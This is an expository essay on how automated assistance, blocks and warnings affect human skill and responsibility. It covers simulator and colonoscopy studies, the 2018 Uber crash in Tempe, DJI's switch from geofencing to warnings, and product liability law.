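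Suppose the software would set the main thruster to 0.5 and the side thrusters to 0.4 to the right. If a person chooses 0.6 and 0.5 to the left, the total is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and the lander carries out both commands. If the person keeps the main thruster at 0.6 but sets the side thrusters to full power to the left, the total is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, and the lander rejects both commands. People were therefore largely free to make small mistakes.

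Participants succeeded in 96.0% of attempts with the software and 38.5% without it. That difference measures how much the software helped during the attempts. To see whether participants also learned from it, Broad and colleagues compared unaided attempts by the 10 people who flew without the software first and the 10 who had already flown with it.

| Course | Unaided success, no earlier flights with help | Unaided success, after flights with help |
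|---|---|---|
| Open | 67% | 77% |
| Moving obstacles | 35% | 44% |
| Narrow gap | 0% | 18% |
| All three | 34% | 46% |

The overall difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but the difference in the narrow gap was. Broad and colleagues take this as evidence that people learn while the software keeps them safe.

However, the people in the right-hand column had already flown each course 10 times, while those in the middle column were new to it, so the extra 12 percentage points may come from practice of any kind. A third group that flew each course 20 times without help would have settled this. Nobody in the first group got through the narrow gap in 100 attempts between them, so 10 more attempts each would plausibly have taught them little, but the experiment didn't test this.

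In the maze experiment, by contrast, people were slower after losing the block. The circle in the maze was probably much easier to control than the lander, so its users had less to gain from the block's protection and may have picked up riskier habits.

### A steering force that disappears

Licensed drivers already know how to stay in a lane, so the danger for them is losing that skill. In one driving-simulator experiment, 32 people drove at a fixed 100 km/h along a lane 3.6 metres wide while also reacting to red squares on the screen. Each person drove for about seven minutes in each of five conditions, one without guidance and four with different kinds of haptic guidance. Two kinds pulled on the wheel only when the car was about to be more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. The other two pulled all the time, one twice as strongly as the other.

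Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without notice just before a bend. The table compares that bend with an identical one earlier in the drive. It shows the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane in each bend, averaged over the drivers.

| Guidance | Earlier bend, guidance on | Bend after guidance stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Beyond half a metre only | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
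| Beyond half a metre, then back to the middle | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The strongest guidance helped drivers most while it was on but left them worst off when it stopped. It was the only version after which they drove significantly worse than drivers who had received no guidance. In a 3.6-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so an average distance of 0.68 metres from the middle is uncomfortably close to the edge. With the strongest guidance on, a driver could have let go of the wheel and still kept closer to the middle than the average unaided driver, and some people nearly did let go.

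By contrast, the simpler version of the edge guidance was active for only 2.8% of the driving time, and most drivers couldn't tell when it had stopped working. It prevented large errors about as well as continuous guidance, but drivers rated ordinary continuous guidance as more satisfying.

The experiment measured a short aftereffect, to which drivers adjusted within seconds. Seven minutes of guidance can hardly destroy years of skill, and nobody has shown that the result would be the same after a year of commuting in a car that keeps itself in the lane.

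For people who lack a skill, even continuous force on the wheel may help. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development in Shared and Cooperative Controls*, describes a simulator experiment on reverse parking with 18 young people who drove less than once a month. Six practised without help, six with a weak guiding force and six with a strong one. The force depended on the car's distance from the ideal path multiplied by the steering-angle error, so it weakened as the driver improved.

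Everyone parked 10 times unaided, 10 times with their group's level of help, and 6 more times unaided. When they started from the same point as in practice, both guided groups followed the ideal path significantly better after the help ended than before it began. The group with the strong force also did better when they chose their own starting point. The group without help showed no significant improvement.

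That result is less conclusive than it looks, because an improvement can be significant in one group and not in another even when both improve by similar amounts. Wada did find that the groups changed differently over the experiment, but that comparison includes the attempts made while the force was on. The parking space and the cars around it were also in the same place on every attempt, so the drivers may have learned that one manoeuvre rather than how to park in general.

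### Wheelchair lessons with a fading force

Marchal-Crespo and colleagues came closest to a full withdrawal test. They built a powered wheelchair for children that used a camera to follow a black line on the floor around a 19-metre circuit. A motor in the joystick pushed the child's hand in the right direction. A game in which the children chased a small robot along the line kept the lesson interesting.

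Twenty-two children without disabilities took part, with an average age between six and seven. The researchers randomly assigned half to a driving lesson with the guiding force and half to one without it. In the guided group, each child drove for 50 seconds unaided, seven and a half minutes with guidance, and 100 seconds unaided again. The guidance weakened gradually during the lesson, until the joystick pushed with about a fifth of its original force for the same error. The other group drove unaided for the whole 10 minutes.

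By the last lap, the guided children had reduced their steering errors significantly more than the unguided children, who had not improved significantly. One girl left the guided group because she was afraid, leaving only 10 children in it. An eight-year-old with severe cerebral palsy also had the guided lesson, and her errors fell by a larger percentage than those of the other children. This is a single case, so it shows only that such a child can benefit.

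Marchal-Crespo and colleagues suggest that the force taught the children when to start a turn. A wheelchair has to begin turning before the line does, and children who learn this by trial and error may settle for a clumsy method that works. The role of timing might explain why some other experiments found the opposite. In *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, people learned to trace a curve while a device either reduced or enlarged their errors, and those with enlarged errors learned more. Tracing a curve at one's own pace requires accuracy but little timing. The learner's starting level matters too. In *Learning a locomotor task*, people who began with little skill improved after practising either without guidance or with enlarged errors, whereas the more skilled did not improve with any method.

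The wheelchair result also depends on how the force was applied. The child could overpower the joystick, felt every correction in the steering hand, and got less help as the lesson went on. Chairs that stop or steer round obstacles in care homes need not have any of these features. Marchal-Crespo and colleagues warn that partly self-driving chairs could keep users from developing skills they are capable of learning.

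### An AI that only points

A warning leaves the action to the operator, so we might reasonably expect it not to affect the operator's skill. The best test of this so far comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. It doesn't move the camera or remove anything, so it is only a warning system.

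Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced the AI software at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

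Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the loss of skill is real and of that size, these doctors miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examine without the software.

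The study was observational, and every doctor in it got the AI at about the same time. There was no comparison group without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Critics pointed out that the doctors were also busier. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the change and 1,382 from after it, including those with AI, and doctors find less when they are tired or hurried.

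The detection rate with the AI on is also hard to explain. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their unaided rate before they had the AI, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would reduce or remove the evidence of lost skill, or the doctors' own searching had deteriorated by more than the software could make up, which would make the loss worse than the headline figure suggests.

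Even if the drop is real, it might not last. The doctors switched between days with the AI and days without it, and those used to seeing its boxes may keep waiting for them when the software is off. That would be an aftereffect like the one in the steering experiment. Testing the same doctors again after a month without AI would show whether their detection recovered.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that warnings are harmless to skill, but it doesn't reliably show how much skill people lose. The effect may depend largely on which part of the task the signal replaces. In this case, the AI searches, and the doctor can confirm or reject what it finds. Constant signals need not reduce skill if people still have to interpret them. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned a new arm movement while hearing a sound that indicated how they were moving. After the sound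 stopped, those who had heard it on every attempt remembered the movement better than those who had heard it on half their attempts.

### What pilots forget

An autopilot flies the plane, so it takes away more practice than any warning or occasional block. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly chosen airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator, using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who may make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The study compared different pilots and did not follow them over time, and long-haul crews also fly larger aircraft.

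Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much of the automation worked. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

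A warning system could weaken a skill that a block might leave intact. A last-moment block takes over an action, while a reliable warning relieves operators of having to notice danger themselves. If the skill of noticing danger fades sooner than the skill of handling the robot, operators who depend on alarms could continue to handle it well but become slower to see danger. No experiment has compared warnings and blocks on the same task, so this remains a guess.

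The obvious remedy for lost skill is regular practice without the automation. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. Airlines can do this because an autopilot is easy to turn off on a quiet flight, and because their pilots, unlike car owners and wheelchair users, already take simulator tests.

### Beginners, experts and months of use

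Help seems most likely to teach people who can't yet do the task. The children, the occasional drivers and the people who could not get the lander through the gap all did better unaided after being helped. Losses appeared among people who were already competent, such as the licensed drivers and perhaps the doctors. But these groups also used different machines, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between the tasks. Testing one system on both beginners and experts would give stronger evidence.

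How often the machine acts probably matters as much. A block like the F-16's, which acts only when the pilot has less than a second left, takes away almost no ordinary practice. A filter that acts for 30% of a drive, as the human-centred one did in the racing simulator, changes much of what the driver would otherwise learn from. Van der Meij and Flacke recommend removing blocks gradually as learners gain experience, because restrictions that suit a beginner can later get in the way. This can be done in a training system but not with an emergency brake, because an experienced driver may need it as much as a beginner does.

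It should also help if operators notice the correction and know the reason for it. In another experiment with a text editor, some learners could take only the correct steps, some could do anything, and some could do anything but were told when they strayed from the method and could start again. On complicated tasks, the last group did best on the later test. The drone pilots who felt a push on the joystick while the software blocked them also gave safer commands than those who felt nothing, although nobody tested them after removing the block. Few studies of cars, wheelchairs or surgical robots have tested whether explaining a correction improves the operator's later skill.

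The largest gap in this evidence is on long-term effects. Apart from the colonoscopy study and the comparisons of pilots, the evidence comes from short training sessions and simulator drives. It can't show what happens to a driver after five years of automatic braking, to a surgeon who trained only with a robot arm that stops at the boundary, or to a care-home resident after six months in a wheelchair that steers.

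Measuring how a machine's help affects unaided skill would take large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 25% in doctors' unaided detection rate, researchers would need about 3,400 examinations in each group, four to five times as many as the Polish study had, and more still to allow for differences between doctors. For drivers, unaided crashes are too rare to count, so researchers would have to test the same people in a simulator every few months with the help switched off.

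## Who is responsible when the machine leaves the decision to a person

People watch a machine less closely when they seldom have to intervene, but they may still be held responsible when it fails. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to deal with emergencies, and Vasquez was looking down. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber.

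The drone maker DJI used to block its drones from flying into airports and other restricted areas. Since January 2025, it has only warned American pilots and left the decision to them, and it has said that the final responsibility is theirs.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) at night on a lit street.

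| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 seconds | The software classifies her as a bicycle but does not expect it to enter the car's lane |
| 1.5 seconds | The software finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it |
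| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| about 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators encountered them on the road and practised for them in training.

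Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. The delay applied when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than the software allowed. It gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after the second was up, the car would use it. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

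When the software recognised the emergency, Herzberg was about 22 metres away, and the car, braking at 7 m/s², would have needed 27 metres to stop. If the braking had built up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, the car would have hit her at roughly 23 mph instead of 39. An immediate alarm would probably have achieved little, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would have braked too late. Uber's design therefore left the emergency to a person when only automatic braking could still help.

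The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a track with a dummy, and the car either stopped short of it or slowed considerably.

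Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems could not run together, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. The journalist Meyer (2019) reported an earlier explanation, that Uber wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, its engineers had solved both problems and left Volvo's systems on. They had also removed the one-second delay, and they reported no increase in false alarms. However, the cars now drove at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show how often they would have braked for false alarms at 45 mph.

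### What the operator could have done

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's face. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the driving time, and glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no input from her at the time. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

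The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with a clear view of Herzberg. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react, so Vasquez could probably have prevented the death.

Uber had good reason to expect inattention. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at watching for failures in automation and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Supervisors could review recordings made inside the cars but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking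 the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings.

The second employee could have made a large difference. If emergencies come at random, an operator who looks away 34% of the time will be looking away in about one in three of them. Two equally inattentive people would both be looking away in about one in nine, as long as neither distracts the other.

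The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### One person charged

The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to a neighbouring county. In March 2019, that county's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She also thought the video of the collision probably misrepresented the scene, and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

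The case then went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the judge that with only one employee in the car, a crash "was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

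Uber paid Herzberg's family a settlement soon after the crash, but it never had to defend its design before a criminal court. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That doubt is justified for the alarm, which left her a fifth of a second to react. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm, and her conviction rests on her failure to do that.

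Prosecutors also charged the driver in a later case. In 2019, a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a red light in California and killed two people. According to WSIU, the driver was believed to be the first motorist using such a system to face a felony charge.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which a person takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the automated system. This can happen to people in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

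One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out because it showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and made the accident worse. Many people then blamed operator error. Elish similarly argues that the focus on the pilots' mistakes in the Air France flight 447 crash drew attention away from automation that had left them with little practice and confusing signals.

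The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with misleading information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and wasn't looking at it, so she bears part of the responsibility. Elish's argument applies more strongly to Uber's choice of safeguards. The company had removed the second employee, switched off the car's factory-installed automatic emergency braking and restricted emergency braking in its own system. That left it depending on one person's attention, which it rarely checked. Another operator might have saved Herzberg that night, but over enough trips, an operator in the fleet would have looked away at the wrong moment.

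Criminal law is badly suited to weighing such choices. The evidence against Vasquez was on video and covered a few seconds, while Uber's decisions were made over months and probably involved many people. That makes it easier to prove a case against an operator than against a company, even if the company could have prevented more deaths.

### Measuring the operator's share

Elish's idea warns that people may misplace blame, but it gives no way to calculate how much an operator deserves. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University have tried to measure a narrower quantity, the operator's causal share in what happens. Their responsibility quantification model (2020) asks how unpredictable the operator's action remains once we know what the machine indicated:

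share = H(action | machine's output) / H(action).

H is entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. For a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1−p, H is −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p), which is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose an alarm goes off in half of all cases, and the operator follows it 90% of the time, stopping when it goes off and carrying on when it doesn't. The operator then stops in half of all cases, so H(action) is 1. Once we know whether the alarm went off, the remaining entropy is 0.47, so the operator's share is 47%. If the operator follows the alarm 99% of the time, the share falls to 8%. If the operator always follows it, or a block without an override enforces the same result, the share is zero.

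Douer and Meyer tested the model in two experiments in which people classified items with the help of automated systems of varying quality. The model's predictions fairly closely matched both how people behaved and how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were bad at the task but had a good system. They followed it less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was good for the results.

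If a rule requires a person to make the final decision but the machine is much better at the task, a sensible person will nearly always follow the machine. Under the model, their causal share is then close to zero, but an accident inquiry may still identify them as the one who made the decision.

Applied to Tempe, the model gives nearly the opposite result. Uber's software held back the brakes, so whether the car stopped in time depended almost entirely on Vasquez, and her share would be close to 100%. That figure describes who could still change the outcome, but it is so high because Uber designed the car that way. The model divides influence between a person and a machine and leaves out the company that designed the machine and the person's job, so it can't settle how much blame Vasquez deserved.

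### DJI turns its no-fly zones into warnings

DJI, the leading maker of small drones, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. Its drones compared their GPS position with a map and would not enter restricted zones, which is called geofencing. According to Fortune (2015), an update that year added temporary zones, such as those above forest fires, and let users with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves. Part of the system was therefore a block with an override.

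DJI began replacing the blocks with warnings in January 2024 in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, and did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) said that the app would alert operators near controlled airspace, "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators", who bear "final responsibility". A pilot can now dismiss the warning and keep flying.

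DJI explained its reasons in a second post a few days later. Its old zones around airports followed an international standard and didn't always match the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) official maps. Operators can get FAA permission to fly near an airport almost instantly through an automated system, but under the old system they then had to apply to DJI as well and wait for an employee to unlock the drone. That could delay police and rescue teams. Most drones must now also broadcast an identification signal, Remote ID, which helps the authorities find the pilot. DJI added that regulators had chosen not to make geofencing compulsory, despite having more than a decade to do so.

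DJI also had a financial reason to drop the zones. Doing so would save on staff, according to The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*.

The complaints about maps and delays describe flights that really were blocked by mistake, but DJI could have fixed both problems and kept the block. It could have loaded the FAA's maps into the old system and unlocked a drone automatically once the FAA approved the flight. Remote ID helps the police find a pilot during or after an illegal flight, but it doesn't keep the drone out as a block does.

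Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, made the critics' main argument, writing that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. Schulman added that removing it could have an enormous impact, especially among pilots who know less about airspace restrictions. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones lighter than 250 grams. Those pilots can therefore fly without either the block or the signal that was supposed to make up for its removal.

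How much a block helps depends on why people enter restricted airspace. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026) describes the pilots whom US authorities tracked down near wildfires as mostly "criminal, careless or clueless". A warning may be enough for pilots who don't know the rules. It does less for careless pilots, who may dismiss it unread, and nothing for those who mean to break the law. A block stops pilots who are careless or don't know the rules, and at least inconveniences those who break the law on purpose.

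### A collision four days before the change

On 9 January 2025, while DJI's no-fly zones were still in force, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. It tore a hole of about 8 by 15 centimetres in the aircraft's wing. The aircraft landed safely but was out of service for a time.

The drone's pilot, Peter Akemann, agreed to plead guilty to unsafe operation of a drone, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*. PetaPixel's *Drone Pilot Who Flew Into Firefighting Airplane Attempts to Avoid Prison* (2025) reported that his lawyers would argue there were mitigating factors, including that Akemann had relied on DJI's geofencing and that it had failed.

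It isn't clear that the drone's geofence failed. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, writes that the drone seems to have stayed outside the restricted areas that day, so it would have had no zone to detect. Avitt, writing for the US Forest Service, says that it did violate a flight restriction. The court held Akemann responsible in any case. DroneDJ (2025) reports a sentence of 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and about $156,000 in payments. The block in the drone did not remove Akemann's duty to check the airspace. But pilots who get used to a block may stop checking for themselves, which would make a gap in its map more dangerous.

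### Drone incursions before and after

If the warnings work much worse than the blocks did, more drones should now be entering restricted areas, but the figures can't show whether they are.

Drone Industry Review (2025) gives 327 reported drone incursions at US airports in the first quarter of 2024 and 411 in the first quarter of 2025. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives later figures from the FAA. Those FAA figures rise and fall with the seasons, so only the same months of different years are comparable.

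The wildfire figures come from UPR's *Drone incursions over the Spokane fires are the latest example* (2026), and PoliticsHome (2025) obtained the figures for UK airports. The last row of the table comes from a survey of crop-spraying companies in AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* (2026).

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports near US airports, January to March | 327 (2024) | 411 (2025), 320 (2026) |
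| Reports near US airports, April to June | no figure | 617 (2025), 601 (2026) |
| Incursions at US wildfires | 23 (2021) | 53 (2025), 19 (2026, to 20 July) |
| Reports at UK airports | 43 (2023) | 70 (2024), 83 (2025, to 9 October) |
| US crop-spraying companies reporting an unsafe encounter | 11% (2023), 16% (2024) | 20% (2025) |

Reports of drones near US airports rose in early 2025 and then fell below their 2024 level, so they show no lasting increase. Many reports may also be wrong. In June 2026, a JetBlue pilot approaching New York reported hitting a drone, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft.

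The Forest Service, which counts differently, recorded 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 in seven years, but 2025 was an unusual year. The Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles accounted for 184 of the 218. Those fires were already burning when DJI made the change on 13 January, and the total doesn't separate sightings before and after that date. After the collision on 9 January, the authorities brought in equipment that detects a drone as soon as someone turns it on. In one day, the team using it tracked down 49 drone flights, some of which might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The count would have risen that month even if pilots had behaved as before.

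The British figures support the critics most, because reports rose by 63% in the year of the change, more than chance would easily explain. But the number of drones may have grown, and PoliticsHome's article is about fears of hostile drones, whose pilots might have evaded DJI's blocks anyway. The crop-spraying survey shows why a rise alone is weak evidence, since unsafe encounters were already becoming more common before the US change and most farmland was probably never in a no-fly zone.

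DJI wrote that the change in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures. Better evidence may exist. Belgium, Germany and France got the warnings in January 2024; Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg got them in June; and other EU countries got them a year after the first group. Researchers could compare incursions in countries that had switched with incursions in countries that had not yet switched. DJI's app could also directly measure how often pilots dismiss a warning and take off.

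Few drone pilots seem to face consequences, and "final responsibility" has little effect on a pilot whom nobody identifies. In 2025, the FAA took action against the licences of eight pilots and fined others, while people reported about 1,860 drone sightings near airports. Many of those sightings were probably mistaken, so these figures understate the chance of a penalty.

### Warnings and safer design in US law

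Product liability law governs whether a maker can avoid paying for an injury by giving a warning. In the United States, this is mostly state law, and judges often draw on summaries from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

Under the 1965 Restatement (Second) of Torts, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, so a product that was safe when they did was not defective. The 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability nearly reverses this. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Where a safer design is practicable, a warning that leaves a significant risk isn't an acceptable substitute.

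The Supreme Court of Texas applied the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Company v. Martinez* (1998). A tyre exploded when a mechanic tried to fit it, a 16-inch tyre, on a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned against this and pictured a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld the verdict against the maker, because competitors used a design that would have made such an explosion less likely. The label did not make the tyre safe, though the maker could use the mechanic's disregard of it in its defence.

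This is close to the rule in ISO 12100 that a warning can't replace a practicable safeguard. A maker doesn't always have to install a block, though, because the injured person usually has to show that the alternative would have been safer overall, and a block that wrongly brakes or pushes an aircraft's nose down may not be. Engineers choose between a warning and a block by how often people heed the warning and how much harm mistaken blocks do, so both are also evidence in court. A maker whose own records show that people ignore four warnings in ten will find it hard to argue that the warning was enough.

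Juries in driver-assistance cases have found both for and against carmakers. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury found for Tesla in a case about a car that swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. Jurors told Reuters that the company had clearly warned that the car couldn't drive itself. That October, Tesla also won a case in Riverside, California, over a crash that killed the driver.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found against Tesla over a 2019 crash in Key Largo. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers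 attentive, and that Tesla should have prevented its use on roads it wasn't designed for, a restriction similar to the geofence DJI had just dropped.

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Verdicts like these don't bind other courts, and the cases differed in their facts as well as their juries. In Miami, the victims were bystanders who had never seen a warning or agreed to any risk.

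### The new European directive

The EU's 2024 product liability directive covers products that go on sale or into service from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if no one was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

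Injured people still have to prove the defect, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. In some cases courts must presume a defect, such as when a product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The EU's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires makers to consider safe design and guards before warnings. If a maker breaches this requirement by relying on a warning sign where a guard was practicable, an injured worker could benefit from the presumption.

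The directive also differs from the Miami verdict in how it treats the operator's mistakes. If a defect and a third person's act together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. In a case like the one in Key Largo, a European court that found the car defective could order the manufacturer to compensate a bystander in full, and the manufacturer could then try to recover part of the money from the driver. Courts can reduce the compensation only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was also at fault. A driver who ignores a warning and is hurt may therefore receive less.

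Manufacturers also remain liable for software updates under their control. If a drone goes on sale under the new rules and an update later removes its no-fly zones, someone it injures could argue that the update made it defective. DJI could answer that regulators never required the zones, so the public wasn't entitled to expect them. No court has decided such a case yet.

### What a block and an override change

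A block also makes its maker responsible for accidents caused by software acting against the operator's wishes, because it is hard to say that the operator made the decision. Boeing, for instance, accepted liability for compensating the victims' families after the second 737 MAX crash. A maker that offers only a warning can't cause that kind of accident, so it has a reason to prefer warnings even where a block would save more lives.

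The law on defective design partly offsets this incentive, because it can also make a maker pay for leaving out a practicable block. That pressure is weaker when proof is difficult. A victim of a missing block has to show that the block would have worked, whereas a mistaken block is easy to trace to the software.

A block may also lead people to expect protection. In the United States, someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly if others rely on it. Akemann's lawyers appealed to the same intuition when they blamed the geofence. DJI had already said its zones had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool", although they had stopped drones from flying for more than a decade. A maker can limit such expectations by stating plainly what the block doesn't cover.

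None of this automatically reduces the operator's duties, because two parties can each be fully at fault for what they did. Akemann was guilty whether or not the geofence had a fault, and Uber's failings did not excuse Vasquez. The percentages that a jury assigns only determine how the damages are divided.

An override returns some responsibility to the operator, but how much depends on how the override works. DJI's 2015 system required pilots to use a verified account to unlock a zone, which made the choice deliberate and easy to trace. Dismissing a warning takes less thought, and people may do it from habit. McGee overrode his car's speed control without deciding to take over, because his foot was on the accelerator while he searched for his phone.

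It seems fair to hold operators responsible for an override only if they knew that the machine had intervened, understood what cancelling it would do, and had time to choose. 737 MAX pilots could switch off the software, but those in the first crash had never heard of it. Designers can make accidental overrides less likely, and blame clearer, by requiring a separate action, such as a firm second press of the pedal. But this also slows down a driver who has good reason to cancel a mistaken block, which can make some emergencies more dangerous.

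## Robots run by learned policies: penalties, enforced limits and safe stopping

In the systems described so far, a person either steered the machine or was supposed to be watching it, as Vasquez was in the Uber car. Many newer robots get only a task from their operator, such as "put the bowl on the plate". A learned policy, which is software trained on recorded examples or by trial and error, chooses every movement. It sends commands many times a second, so nobody has time to act on a warning about any one of them. The designer can make the policy count danger against a movement when choosing it, or add separate software that blocks dangerous movements after the policy has chosen them.

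### The price of a shortcut

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that saves 5 seconds but brings it 0.2 metres closer to a person than it should be. If its planner adds a penalty of 10 seconds for each metre too close, the penalty is 2 seconds, so the planner takes the shortcut. At 30 seconds per metre, the penalty is 6 seconds, so it takes the longer route. The choice changes at 25 seconds per metre. But even at 30, the planner would take the shortcut if it saved 7 seconds.

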